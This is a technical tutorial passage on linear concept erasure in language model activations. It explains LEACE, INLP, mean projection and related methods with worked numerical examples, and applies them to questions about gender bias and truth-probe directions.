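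### From the theorem to a formula

Suppose an edit has the form r(h) = Ph + b, where P is a matrix. Let Σ_hz be the matrix of covariances between activation entries (rows) and classes (columns). The edit changes these covariances to PΣ_hz, so by the theorem it erases the label exactly when P sends every column of Σ_hz to zero.

Many matrices do this, including the zero matrix, which destroys everything. LEACE chooses the P and b that minimise the average of ‖r(h) − h‖², the squared distance that an activation moves. The procedure is:

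1. Subtract the overall mean μ from the activation.
2. Whiten the result by multiplying it by W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance of all the data.
3. Find the part that covaries with the label, by projecting orthogonally onto the subspace spanned by the columns of WΣ_hz. Call this projection Q.
4. Undo the whitening by multiplying by W⁻¹.
5. Subtract the result from the original activation.

In one line,

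r(h) = h − W⁻¹QW(h − μ).

If the activations don't vary in some dimensions, Σ has no inverse. W is then the pseudoinverse of Σ^(1/2), which inverts Σ^(1/2) in the dimensions that vary and is zero in the others. The pseudoinverse of W replaces W⁻¹, and the formula does not change the dimensions without variation.

Erasing a label with k classes removes at most k − 1 dimensions. The k entries of the label always sum to one, so the columns of Σ_hz sum to the covariance between the activation and a constant, which is zero. At most k − 1 of the columns can therefore be linearly independent. Erasing a true/false label removes one dimension. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT by removing 17 dimensions, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and left some of the information.

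### The two-coordinate example again

The example used to compare fitting methods had a within-class covariance Σ_W with rows (1, 0) and (0, 4) and a mean difference δ = (2, 2). Suppose the classes are balanced, with the false mean at (0, 0) and the true mean at (2, 2), so μ = (1, 1). The covariance of all the data then has rows (2, 1) and (1, 5).

The whitening matrix W has the rows (0.74, −0.09) and (−0.09, 0.46), to two decimal places. It turns δ into (1.29, 0.74), which points along (7, 4). Projecting onto that line and undoing the whitening gives W⁻¹QW, with both rows equal to (0.8, 0.2). Subtracting this from the identity matrix gives

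P = rows (0.2, −0.2) and (−0.8, 0.8).

P sends (2, 2) to (0, 0), as the theorem requires. The activation (3, 1) differs from the overall mean by (2, 0). P turns this difference into (0.4, −1.6), and adding back the mean gives (1.4, −0.6). The activation has moved by (−1.6, −1.6), which is in the opposite direction to the mean difference. Both class means move to (1, 1).

With two classes we can skip the whitening matrix, because the formula simplifies to

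r(h) = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ, where w = Σ_W⁻¹δ.

This w is Fisher's direction, here proportional to (4, 1). Using Σ instead of Σ_W gives the same edit, because it changes only the length of w. LEACE thus uses both of the directions that earlier seemed to be alternatives. It moves each activation along the mean difference, by a distance determined by the activation's score along Fisher's direction.

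LEACE and the orthogonal projection that removes δ both erase the label completely, but in this example LEACE has the smaller mean squared change. If h − μ = (a, b), LEACE subtracts (0.8a + 0.2b) times (1, 1). The variance of 0.8a + 0.2b is 1.8 and the squared length of (1, 1) is 2, so the mean squared change is 3.6. The orthogonal projection subtracts (0.5a + 0.5b) times (1, 1). The variance of 0.5a + 0.5b is 2.25, so the mean squared change is 4.5.

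### Why the cheapest erasure is oblique

An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point of a given subspace, but a different subspace may allow a smaller edit. Erasure determines which vectors P must send to zero, but not the subspace onto which P projects. In the example, LEACE moves all the activations onto a line perpendicular to (4, 1) instead of one perpendicular to (1, 1).

The proof for two classes is short. Let A = I − P, so that the subtracted part is A(h − μ). P must send δ to zero, so Aδ = δ, which means that each row aᵢ of A satisfies aᵢ·δ = δᵢ. The mean squared change is the sum of aᵢᵀΣaᵢ over the rows, so we can minimise each row's term separately. This means finding the score with the smallest variance for a given gap between the class means, which is the problem Fisher's discriminant solves. The solution is aᵢ = δᵢw/(w·δ), and stacking these rows gives the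 simplified formula above.

Each row of P is optimal by itself, so giving some coordinates more weight than others doesn't change the answer. Belrose and colleagues prove more generally that the same P minimises the mean squared change under every norm that comes from an inner product. This matters because nobody knows which distances between activations are important to the network.

Their example makes the saving easier to see. Let the first coordinate and the label each be 1 or −1, independently of each other, and let the second coordinate be their sum. Only the second coordinate carries information about the label. The best orthogonal projection sets it to zero, for a mean squared change of 2. The best oblique projection replaces it with a copy of the first coordinate, for a mean squared change of 1. The copy is independent of the label and keeps the half of the second coordinate's variance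 that came from the first coordinate.

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) shows that projecting out the mean difference, a common way of suppressing a behaviour in a language model, is identical to LEACE when the activations are already whitened and centred. Real activations are far from whitened, so this projection makes a larger edit than it needs to.

Two projections that send the same vectors to zero keep the same information, because each output is a linear function of the other. In an erasure test, a new linear probe fitted without a penalty can therefore recover as much after LEACE as after an orthogonal projection that sends the same vectors to zero. The results can differ if the probe has a penalty, as it almost always does when there are more dimensions than examples. They can also differ a great deal if the edited activations go back into the network, whose weights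 were trained on unedited activations.

### Erasing gender from BERT

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, each labelled with the person's profession and a binary gender. They used it to erase gender from BERT's last-layer activation for the special token at the start of each biography, which serves as a summary of the text. Logistic regression classifiers trained on the edited activations predicted gender no better than chance. RLACE, an earlier method that searches for a projection by gradient descent, came close to this result with a small edit, but LEACE was about a hundred times faster.

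They then looked at a classifier that predicts profession from the same activations. For each profession, they measured bias as the difference between the share of women and the share of men whom the classifier identifies correctly. The "gap" in the table is the root mean square of these differences over all professions.

| Activations and classifier | Profession accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
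| After erasing gender | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After erasing gender, with the classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Erasing gender lowered accuracy by two points and more than halved the gap. The gap also became less tied to stereotype, since its correlation with the percentage of women in each profession fell from 0.87 to 0.39. But refitting the classifier on the edited activations reversed about two thirds of the reduction in the gap, while raising accuracy by 0.8 points.

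This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the averages over all women and all men. LEACE doesn't equalise the averages for women and men within each profession, which is where the gap is measured, so a refitted classifier can use whatever differences remain there.

The same limitation affects truth probes. In the earlier example where geography and arithmetic encode truth in opposite directions, the true and false means of the pooled data are equal, so LEACE changes nothing, and a separate probe in each domain still classifies perfectly. To erase truth within every domain, P has to map each domain's δ to zero, which removes up to one dimension per domain. A paper that reports erasing truth from a mixture of domains should specify whether truth was erased only in the pooled data or within each domain.

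### Variants

*Oracle LEACE* can be used when the label of every activation is known, including those to be edited later. It predicts each activation from its label by linear regression and subtracts the difference between that prediction and the overall mean. With balanced true and false classes, it subtracts ½δ from every true activation and adds ½δ to every false one. In the two-coordinate example, the mean squared change is 2, compared with 3.6 for ordinary LEACE, which has to estimate the label from the activation.

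The drawback of the oracle edit is that it depends on the label and can leave a trace of it. Suppose that activations along one coordinate are always 0 or 1. Three quarters of the true ones are 1, and three quarters of the false ones are 0, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. Since δ = 0.5, the oracle edit moves true activations to −0.25 or 0.75 and false ones to 0.25 or 1.25. The means are now equal, but the four values are all different, so a lookup table recovers every label. EleutherAI reports that networks trained from scratch on oracle-edited data often extract the concept better than networks trained on the original activations. Ordinary LEACE applies one fixed function to every activation without seeing the label, so it can't add information about the label. I would use ordinary LEACE for an erasure test that ends with training new probes, even when all the labels are available.

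LEACE also works with *continuous labels*, such as the log probability of a sentence. The same formula applies, with Σ_hz containing the covariances between the representation and the numerical label. The guarantee is narrower. It ensures only that no linear regression can predict the label with a lower squared error than always predicting the label's average.

Using this version to remove text likelihood before fitting a truth probe often removes much of the truth signal too, because the two are closely correlated. After the erasure, every linear score of the activations is uncorrelated with likelihood. If truth and likelihood have a correlation of ρ, such a score can explain at most 1 − ρ² of the variance in truth. That limit is 28% for the affirmative city statements of Marks and Tegmark, where ρ was 0.85, and about 10% for their Spanish translations, where it was 0.95. No choice of projection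 can avoid this loss. It is better to balance the data with negated statements first, then erase likelihood if any trace remains.

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure this side effect. They score how readable a concept is by how much a probe improves on the best constant guess, erase a second concept with LEACE, and record the fraction of the first concept's score that disappears. They also found that transforming the activations to separate an unwanted concept from the task before erasing it raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples by about 22 points on average, with a similar amount of the unwanted concept still readable.

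Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, designed *SPLINCE* to handle the conflict differently. P must reduce the activations' covariance with the erased label to zero while leaving their covariance with a second label exactly unchanged.

In the two-coordinate example, suppose the covariance with the protected label points along (1, 0). LEACE would change (1, 0) to (0.2, −0.8). The only matrix that leaves (1, 0) unchanged and sends (1, 1) to zero has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 0), and its mean squared change is 10 instead of 3.6. With thousands of dimensions, many matrices can meet both requirements, so the increase can be far smaller. If the two covariances point in the same direction, no matrix can meet both.

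SPLINCE is most useful when the component that uses the activations stays fixed, such as the later layers of a language model. If SPLINCE deletes the same subspace as LEACE, a classifier refitted without regularization performs equally well after either method, for the reason given above.

A variant called LEACE-Switch reverses a concept instead of erasing it by doubling the subtracted term in the LEACE formula. This changes the sign of the covariance with the label, which swaps the true and false means in the two-coordinate example. Gaintseva and colleagues, who introduced the variant, prove that it is the smallest edit of its kind, provided every example belongs either to the concept or to its complement.

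### Fitting it in practice

LEACE needs only the mean, Σ and Σ_hz, all of which a program can update batch by batch without storing the activations. EleutherAI's software package, *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, has a streaming mode that does this. For activations with 8,192 entries, Σ has 67 million entries and takes up about 270 MB in 32-bit numbers. The finished eraser is much smaller because it has to store only a few vectors per class. In their language-model experiments, Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from every layer, using about four million tokens to fit the erasers.

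Truth datasets are usually far smaller, and the plain formula then overfits. With 960 examples and 8,192 dimensions, a linear regression can normally reproduce every training label exactly. If the classes are balanced, w·(h − μ)/(w·δ) is then ½ for every true training example and −½ for every false one. LEACE therefore makes the same edit as oracle LEACE on its training data and leaves the same label-dependent traces. On new examples, it moves activations according to a score fitted to both noise and truth.

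Shrinkage reduces the problem by replacing Σ with a weighted average of Σ and a multiple of the identity matrix, similar to adding λ to every variance in Fisher's discriminant. The package uses a version that sets the amount of shrinkage automatically from the sample covariance and the number of examples (Belrose, 2023, *Use shrinkage for (cross-)covariance estimation*). Shrinkage doesn't weaken the guarantee on the training data, because P sends δ to zero whatever covariance matrix we use for whitening. It only makes the edit larger than the minimum estimated from the sample, and with complete shrinkage LEACE becomes the orthogonal projection. With or without shrinkage, LEACE doesn't guarantee that the class means will be equal on new data.

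Whitening divides by standard deviations, some of which are tiny, so it can magnify rounding errors. Models often store activations in 16-bit formats with only two or three significant digits, so converting them to 32 or 64 bits before accumulating the covariances is safer. Subtracting a running mean from each batch is also safer than computing the average of hhᵀ and subtracting μμᵀ at the end, since those two matrices can be large and nearly equal. The cutoff below which a variance counts as zero should be relative to the largest variance, because the scale of activations differs between models.

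Oblique projections, unlike orthogonal ones, can also lengthen individual activations. In the two-coordinate example, P turns a deviation of (1, −1) from the mean into (0.4, −1.6), which is 17% longer. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer, the activations in some models grew until the output was no longer a number. To fix this, they compared the total variance before and after the edit and, if it had risen, blended P with the orthogonal projection until the two totals matched. The blend still erases the concept because both matrices send δ to zero. In exact arithmetic, LEACE can't increase the total variance of the fitting data, so an increase there suggests rounding or an error in the estimated covariance.

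A simple check is to fit a new logistic regression to the edited training data and look at its weights. In the package's example, which uses 2,048 synthetic vectors of 128 entries each, the largest weight is above 0.1 before erasure and below 0.0001 after. If the weights stay well above zero, the likely causes are low precision or a mismatch between the data used to fit the eraser and the data being edited.

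## Removing directions one at a time with INLP

Before LEACE, researchers often erased a concept by training a probe, deleting the direction it used, and repeating until new probes failed. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced this procedure as *iterative nullspace projection*, or INLP. INLP erases concepts less cleanly than LEACE, but researchers still use it because it produces a list of directions that each predict the concept, which LEACE doesn't.

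### The algorithm

The *nullspace* of a direction w is the set of vectors whose score along w is zero. INLP starts with P equal to the identity matrix and then repeats these steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the projected activations Ph.
2. Divide the classifier's direction by its length to get a vector uᵢ of length 1.
3. Project onto the nullspace of uᵢ by replacing P with (I − uᵢuᵢᵀ)P.
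4. Stop if a newly trained classifier does no better on held-out examples than always guessing the most common class. Otherwise, start another round.

With more than two classes, the classifier has a direction for each class, and one round removes all of them.

Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the product of the projections is itself a projection (products of projections aren't always projections). Gradient descent that starts from w = 0 only adds multiples of the training activations to w. After the first round, those activations have no component along u₁, so neither does the second direction. For a two-class label, n rounds therefore give P = I − u₁u₁ᵀ − … − uₙuₙᵀ, which removes n dimensions.

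Multiplying many matrices accumulates rounding errors. Ravfogel and colleagues avoid this by adding up the matrices uᵢuᵢᵀ and computing the orthogonal projection onto the nullspace of the sum. A vector v belongs to that nullspace only if the sum of the squared scores (uᵢ·v)² is zero, which means v is perpendicular to every uᵢ. The projection is therefore correct even if the trained directions are slightly off perpendicular to each other.

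Researchers often fix the number of rounds in advance. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds for word vectors and 300 for BERT's representations of biographies, and acknowledge that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. INLP needs enough rounds to make the concept unreadable, but too many rounds delete other information.

Their word-vector experiment used GloVe, which assigns one vector to each word. They scored the 150,000 most common words along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", and labelled the 7,500 words at each end male-biased and female-biased. INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at separating the two groups from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, as expected, because INLP targets only linear information. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man", lowered linear accuracy to 80.7%, while ten rounds of INLP lowered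 it to 54.4%.

The number of rounds INLP runs must depend on something other than how many directions define the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues assigned every gender label by a score along a single direction, yet they concluded that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace.

### Why one round is rarely enough

The two-coordinate example shows what the extra rounds are doing. Its within-class covariance Σ_W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 4), and its mean difference is δ = (2, 2). Fisher's direction, (4, 1), is the best linear probe, with an AUROC of 0.94. Once we remove it, the activations vary only along (1, −4). The gap between the class means along that line is

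6/√65 ≈ 0.74 standard deviations,

so a fresh probe still reaches an AUROC of about 0.70. A second round removes (1, −4) too, and every activation is then at (0, 0). INLP has erased the concept by erasing everything.

If we remove the mean difference (1, 1) instead, one of the two dimensions remains, (1, −1), and the two classes have the same mean along it. A new probe then has an AUROC of 0.5.

Erasure is complete when Pδ = 0, by the equal-means theorem. For INLP, this means that δ must lie in the span of the removed directions. Removing a direction whose cosine with the remaining mean difference is c reduces the squared length of that difference by a fraction c². In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the directions that classified best had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, so removing one of them would do little to erase the concept, taking away just 6% to 21% of the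 squared length.

The number of rounds also depends on how heavily the researcher penalizes large weights when training the classifier. With a very heavy penalty, logistic regression returns almost exactly a multiple of δ, and INLP finishes in about one round. INLP may take dozens of rounds on the same activations and labels if the penalty is light.

### Mean projection

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed removing δ directly, a method they call *mean projection*. They observed that a support vector machine, the classifier INLP often uses, chooses its direction from the examples near the class boundary and can ignore where most of the examples lie, whereas the class means depend on every example. A label with k classes needs k − 1 mean projections.

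They repeated the GloVe experiments with both methods.

| Measure | INLP | Mean projection |
|---|---|---|
| Linear accuracy, two classes | 50.5% after 14 rounds | 50.6% after one projection |
| Accuracy of a small neural network | 85.0% | 81.6% |
| Changes among the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words | 43 of 120 | 8 of 120 |
| Correlation with human ratings of word similarity (0.373 at first) | 0.489 | 0.385 |

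The INLP figures in the last three rows are for 35 rounds. INLP appears to do better in the last row, but the benefit evidently came from reducing the number of dimensions, rather than from removing subtle traces of gender that the mean difference misses. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this by following one mean projection with 34 projections along random directions, drawn from those in which the data vary. The correlation rose to 0.478 on average, close to INLP's result. Even 35 random projections with no attempt to remove gender raised it to 0.447. Most of INLP's improvement also came between rounds 8 and 14, when a linear classifier could barely detect gender any more.

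Mean projection is sensitive to outliers, because a few of them can pull a class mean away from most of the class. The projection still makes the means equal, but a threshold might then classify most examples correctly, as in the earlier example of eight activations with equal means. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also describe a version that replaces the mean with the Tukey median, a central point that outliers affect much less. This version has a guarantee on the number of misclassified examples, but finding the median in hundreds of dimensions takes too much computation.

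A study of truth across domains needs to erase a label within every group, which is harder than erasing it only overall. For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession, so that gender could not be predicted among nurses or professors, as well as overall. Haghighatkhah and colleagues instead removed one mean difference for each of the 28 professions. With BERT's representations, profession accuracy was 75.2% after the 28 mean projections and 74.7% after 300 rounds of INLP. INLP reduced the gender gap in accuracy further, to 0.065 compared with 0.083, but the mean projections achieved most of the reduction with less than a tenth as many directions.

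### The cost of the extra rounds

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues measured how the extra rounds affect BERT. They erased part of speech from the activations at one layer, ran the later layers on the edited activations, and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting missing words. Elazar and colleagues had introduced this kind of test as *amnesic probing*.

Each round of INLP removed one dimension for each of the 18 tags. After 20 rounds, it had removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions.

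The two methods also suggested different conclusions about the model. INLP harmed word prediction most when applied at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues point out that INLP's effect is hard to attribute to part of speech when the edit removes hundreds of dimensions. Their control deleted a random subspace of 18 dimensions, which is a fair comparison for LEACE but not for INLP. INLP would need a control that deletes 360 random dimensions, to separate the effect of losing part of speech from the effect of losing nearly half the space.

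### When the probe learns a correlated feature

So far, INLP's directions have been inefficient, but all of them separated the classes. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, made a more serious objection. They argued that a probe also uses features that merely correlate with the concept, so INLP removes those features too. They consider a network with a main task, such as predicting someone's profession, and a concept to erase, such as gender. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

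- Some coordinates of the activation depend on the concept, and the others serve the main task.
- The concept coordinates alone separate the concept's classes perfectly.
- Consider the best probe that uses only the concept coordinates. Among the examples closest to its boundary, the main-task coordinates also separate the concept's classes.
- The activations are fixed and centred, and INLP's probe is the one with the widest margin.

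The first two assumptions favour INLP, since the probe can be 100% accurate without the main-task coordinates. Kumar and colleagues prove that the probe still gives those coordinates some weight. Tilting it slightly towards them moves the closest examples further from the boundary. This widens the margin, because the other examples are already further away.

Six invented activations illustrate the damage, where the first coordinate is used for the main task and the second encodes the concept. The activations are (1, 1), (1, 3) and (−1, 3) when the concept is true, and (−1, −1), (−1, −3) and (1, −3) when it is false. The second coordinate alone separates the two classes, with the closest examples 1 unit from the boundary. The direction (1, 1) puts the closest examples √2 ≈ 1.41 units away, which is the widest possible margin. A max-margin probe therefore weights the main-task coordinate as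 heavily as the concept coordinate.

Removing (1, 1) turns the activation (1, 3) into (−1, 1). Before the edit, a classifier that predicted the main-task label from the sign of the first coordinate was right about all six activations. It is now wrong about (1, 3) and (−1, −3), and it can't classify (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which have both moved to (0, 0). After the edit, the first coordinate is also zero or negative when the concept is true, and zero or positive when it is false. So a classifier that didn't use the concept before the edit now depends on it. A second round of INLP would remove the last remaining dimension.

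The theorem generalizes this. If the probe uses both sets of coordinates, the first round mixes them in a way that later rounds can't undo. If it uses only the main-task coordinates, the first round damages those and leaves the concept untouched. As long as each probe finds a new direction in which the activations still vary, the activations keep shrinking, so enough rounds can destroy all the information in them.

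To test this without the assumptions, Kumar and colleagues built classifiers on which a correct erasure should have no effect. They trained each classifier only on examples with one value of the concept, so it had no reason to use the concept. They then froze it, applied INLP to the activations, and varied how often the concept and task labels agreed in INLP's training data, from 50% (no correlation) upwards.

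In a synthetic dataset, the task was to detect number words in a sentence, and the concept was sentence length. The classifier's accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every level of correlation, and it fell faster when the correlation was higher. In a real dataset, the task was to recognise contradictions between two sentences, and the concept was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". INLP reduced this classifier to guessing at every level of correlation except zero. Two sets of tweets gave similar results, with accuracies below 60%.

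Stopping INLP when accuracy first fell didn't solve the problem, because the classifier had already become more dependent on sentence length. With 80% agreement in the synthetic dataset, accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. At that point, changing sentence length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP.

Some of this criticism applies to every erasure method. In the six-activation example, the mean difference points along (1, 7), about 8 degrees from the concept coordinate, because the task and concept labels are correlated. Removing it does much less damage, though, because the first coordinate keeps its sign in all six activations. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any method that relies on a probing classifier will fail in a similar way. I think that the correlation in the data is the more basic problem, and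 that INLP makes it worse by choosing directions for their margin and removing so many of them.

Text likelihood is the obvious feature that correlates with truth. A truth probe may use likelihood in the first round even if it could classify the statements without it, and probes in later rounds probably rely more on such features because INLP has already removed the best truth directions. The fifth direction INLP finds is therefore less likely to represent truth than the first.

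### Stratified INLP

INLP finds one predictive direction after another, which makes it a poor eraser but useful for learning what kinds of direction exist. For a true/false label, LEACE deletes δ and doesn't list the other directions that predict truth. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that INLP is not ideal for erasure. They chose it because it is a practical way to find several mutually perpendicular truth directions with high accuracy, and they wanted to know whether such directions exist and how widely each one generalises.

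In their data, an ordinary probe trained on definitional statements transfers almost perfectly to empirical ones, so it can't show whether there is also a direction specific to definitions. Their method, *Stratified INLP*, removes whatever the domains share before looking for what is left in each.

1. Pool the training data from all the domains and run several rounds of INLP. The resulting directions are the candidates for domain-general truth.
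2. Project out those directions. Run INLP on a smaller group, the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements, and then on the same group without the logical ones.
3. Project out everything found so far. For each domain separately, run INLP on that domain's data alone. The resulting directions are the candidates for domain-specific truth.
4. Test every direction on every domain.

The second step removes directions that several domains share but others lack. Without this step, a direction common to definitional and empirical statements could appear in the third step and look like a poor example of a domain-specific direction.

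The paper is inconsistent about how many directions the first two steps removed. The main text describes 14, while one figure caption lists 22 and another gives 21. The captions also list an extra group, made up of existing honesty tests. The pattern of results is the same in all of these descriptions.

The first domain-general direction was accurate in every domain, with accuracy ranging from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test in which a model conceals insider trading. The next few, each perpendicular to the ones before, were also highly accurate across the domains. The directions from the third step were accurate on the domain they came from, but most were near chance on the others.

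These accuracies hold for the original activations as well as the edited ones. A direction v from the third step is perpendicular to every direction the earlier steps removed, so removing them doesn't change the score v gives an activation h (v·Ph = v·h). Ying and colleagues have therefore shown that the original activations contain some directions that predict truth in every domain they studied and others that predict it in only one.

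### What the directions do not count

Finding five accurate, perpendicular, domain-general directions doesn't show that the network encodes truth five times. A single projection can erase a true/false label from pooled data, however many directions INLP finds. In the two-coordinate example, INLP finds (4, 1) and (1, −4), with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.70. If all domains had the same class means and covariance, each direction would work equally well in every one. But truth shifts the activations along only one vector, (2, 2), and each direction captures part of that shift.

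The number of directions INLP finds also depends on the probe. Ying and colleagues chose a light penalty for their transfer probes. If they also used it for Stratified INLP, a heavier penalty would probably have given fewer accurate directions, because the first round would have removed more of the mean difference.

If the mean differences are linearly independent, the earlier formula for a joint direction can produce any pattern of gaps between the two classes' average scores, not only a gap of 1 in every domain. This also makes it less surprising that both general and specific directions exist.

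In the invented three-domain example, the mean differences were (1, 3, 0) for geography, (1, 2, 0) for arithmetic and (1, 0, 4) for flattery, with a spread of 1 in every coordinate. No single coordinate was specific to geography, but the direction (−2, 1, 0.5) has a gap of 1 for geography and 0 for the other two domains, so it is a geography-specific truth direction by the definition used so far. It separates true from false geography statements poorly, with an AUROC of 0.62. The accuracy of a domain-specific direction is therefore much more informative than its existence. The specific directions in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct were accurate on their own domains, so the general directions had not captured everything that separates true from false in those domains.

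The order of the steps can also make separate truth directions look partly shared. In the earlier example of two domains that share nothing, the mean differences are (2, 0) and (0, 2). If each domain is centred at the origin, the pooled probe finds (1, 1). This direction works in both domains, so INLP lists it as domain-general, even though the network encodes truth separately in each. Removing it makes the pooled class means equal, and INLP moves on to the single domains. In the first domain it finds (1, −1), which has an AUROC of 0.84 there and 0.16 in the second, so it seems to be a truth direction that inverts between domains.

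With only two domains, scores well below chance would reveal this problem, but with many domains the drop below chance is much smaller. Suppose ten domains have mean differences at right angles to one another, each with a gap of 3.3 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.99. After we remove the pooled direction, the probe for one domain has an AUROC of about 0.40 in each of the others, which is easy to mistake for chance. The near-chance scores that Ying and colleagues report are therefore compatible with either a real common direction or one that the pooling created. The transfer tests are some evidence of a real common direction for the five ordinary truth types, since probes trained on a single type already work on the rest. For flattery, where transfer is poor, the accurate general directions could still be sums of unrelated ones.

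## Erasing one domain and testing the others

Stratified INLP starts by pooling the domains, which can itself create directions that look shared. To avoid this, researchers can erase truth using data from only one domain and measure the effect in the others. They can also erase the domain label and test whether truth probes then transfer better.

### Erasing truth in one domain

The procedure is:

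1. Fit LEACE to the true/false label, using training examples from domain A only.
2. Apply the resulting edit, unchanged, to the activations of every domain.
3. Train new probes on the edited activations of each domain, and test each probe on every domain.
4. Compare this transfer matrix with the original one.
5. Repeat with each of the other domains in the role of A.

The third step needs new probes because an old probe can fail on edited activations that still contain the information. Punglia and colleagues saw this when they projected ten language components out of the activations at a middle layer. A probe trained on unedited activations fell to 24–36% accuracy in three of their four models, while new probes still identified the language almost perfectly. Removing ten components chosen without language labels also disrupted the old probe in those three models, so its failure wasn't specific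 to language.

Researchers who average activations over tokens can apply LEACE before or after averaging. Both orders give the same result because LEACE only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) confirms this to within rounding error, but notes that LEACE's guarantee of erasure then covers only the average. A probe might still detect the concept in individual tokens.

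### Results for five kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues ran this experiment on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, erasing each of the five ordinary truth types in turn. After each erasure, new probes trained on the erased type performed at chance, as expected, while new probes trained on the other types worked about as well in their own domains as before. Before erasure, probes had transferred very well between the truth types. Afterward, a probe could still work well in some domains but fail completely in others, depending on both the erased type and the probe's training domain.

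Ying and colleagues conclude from the surviving probes that distinct, domain-specific truth directions exist, and from the selective failures that truth types share "partially overlapping but distinct sets of directions". The evidence is better for partial overlap than for separate encoding.

### Why a surviving probe is weak evidence

With a true/false label, LEACE removes only the dimension along δ_A, so it equalises the true and false means in domain B only if δ_B is parallel to δ_A. Otherwise, part of δ_B remains, and a new probe can use it.

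Suppose δ_A = (2, 2, 0) and δ_B = (2, 0, 2), with independent noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. Truth shifts the first coordinate by the same amount in both domains. Because the noise is equal in every direction, LEACE removes δ_A by orthogonal projection, and B's mean difference becomes

δ_B − [(δ_A·δ_B)/‖δ_A‖²] δ_A = (2, 0, 2) − ½(2, 2, 0) = (1, −1, 2).

The length of B's mean difference falls from √8 ≈ 2.83 to √6 ≈ 2.45, so B's AUROC falls only from 0.977 to 0.958, even though the domains share a coordinate.

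The direction (1, −1, 2) is at chance in A and accurate in B, so it is specific to B by the definition used so far. But it includes the shared coordinate, and it fails in A only because A's shifts along the first two coordinates cancel in this direction. Deleting the shared coordinate completely would still leave B with a mean difference of (0, 0, 2) and an AUROC of 0.92.

The next table covers other angles between the directions of two domains. Each domain's own probe has an AUROC of 0.99 before the erasure. The noise is again equal in every direction (otherwise the cosine has to be measured after whitening).

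| Cosine of δ_A and δ_B | A's probe on B, before | B's new probe on B, after erasing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.63 |

The results of Ying and colleagues seem to contradict the last row. Their definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements, yet erasing one truth type hardly affected the others. The likely reason is that once AUROC is near 1, it barely changes with the distance between the classes. If the classes are 6 standard deviations apart, a cosine of 0.55 between the mean differences is enough for a transfer AUROC of 0.99, and B's own AUROC after the erasure is still 0.9998. The probes that still work after erasure therefore show that the mean differences of the truth types aren't parallel, which is much weaker evidence than would be needed to show that the types are encoded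 separately. Reporting the gap in standard deviations as well as the AUROC would make such results easier to interpret.

B can also stay readable because of errors in the estimate of δ_A. Suppose the eraser is fitted to 480 true and 480 false statements, with noise of variance 1 in each of 100 dimensions and an actual distance of 3.3 between the class means. A new domain with the same mean difference as A would then keep an AUROC of up to about 0.67. A useful control is to fit the eraser on half of A's examples and treat the other half as a new domain.

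A third possibility is that a correlated feature still predicts the label after erasure. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an invented example in which speakers use "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, so the choice of verb reveals the number even after the number direction is erased. Similarly, text likelihood might still predict truth in domain B after erasure has removed a truth direction that B shares with A.

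Removing a whole subspace is a harsher test than removing one direction. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) applies this test to bilingual models that produce numerical answers. It removes the subspace that represents the answers in one language, then evaluates the model in the other language, keeping that language's mean activation in place. One of its controls removes a random subspace of the same rank.

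### What changes in transfer can show

Whether a probe transfers from B to a third domain C depends on the dot product of their mean differences. With equal noise in every direction, erasing truth in A changes that dot product to

δ_B·δ_C − (δ_A·δ_B)(δ_A·δ_C)/‖δ_A‖².

The subtracted term is zero unless both B and C overlap with δ_A. If the example has a fourth coordinate, with δ_A = (2, 2, 0, 0), δ_B = (2, 0, 2, 0) and δ_C = (2, 0, 0, 2), erasing δ_A reduces the dot product of δ_B and δ_C from 4 to 2. The AUROC of B's probe on C then falls from 0.84 to 0.72, while the AUROC within B falls only from 0.977 to 0.958, so transfer is the more sensitive test for shared structure.

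In this example, all three domains share one direction, each has one of its own, and no direction is shared by only some of them. Erasing A then shrinks the gap that B's probe achieves by the same factor in every remaining domain (0.58 here), so it can't ruin transfer to one domain and leave transfer to another intact. The selective failures are therefore good evidence that some directions are shared by only some of the domains. If B's probe fails on C after the erasure but still works on D, most of what B and C had in common lay along δ_A, while B and D share something outside it. Some of the unevenness could still come from the AUROC, which barely changes when the classes of a test domain start out very far apart.

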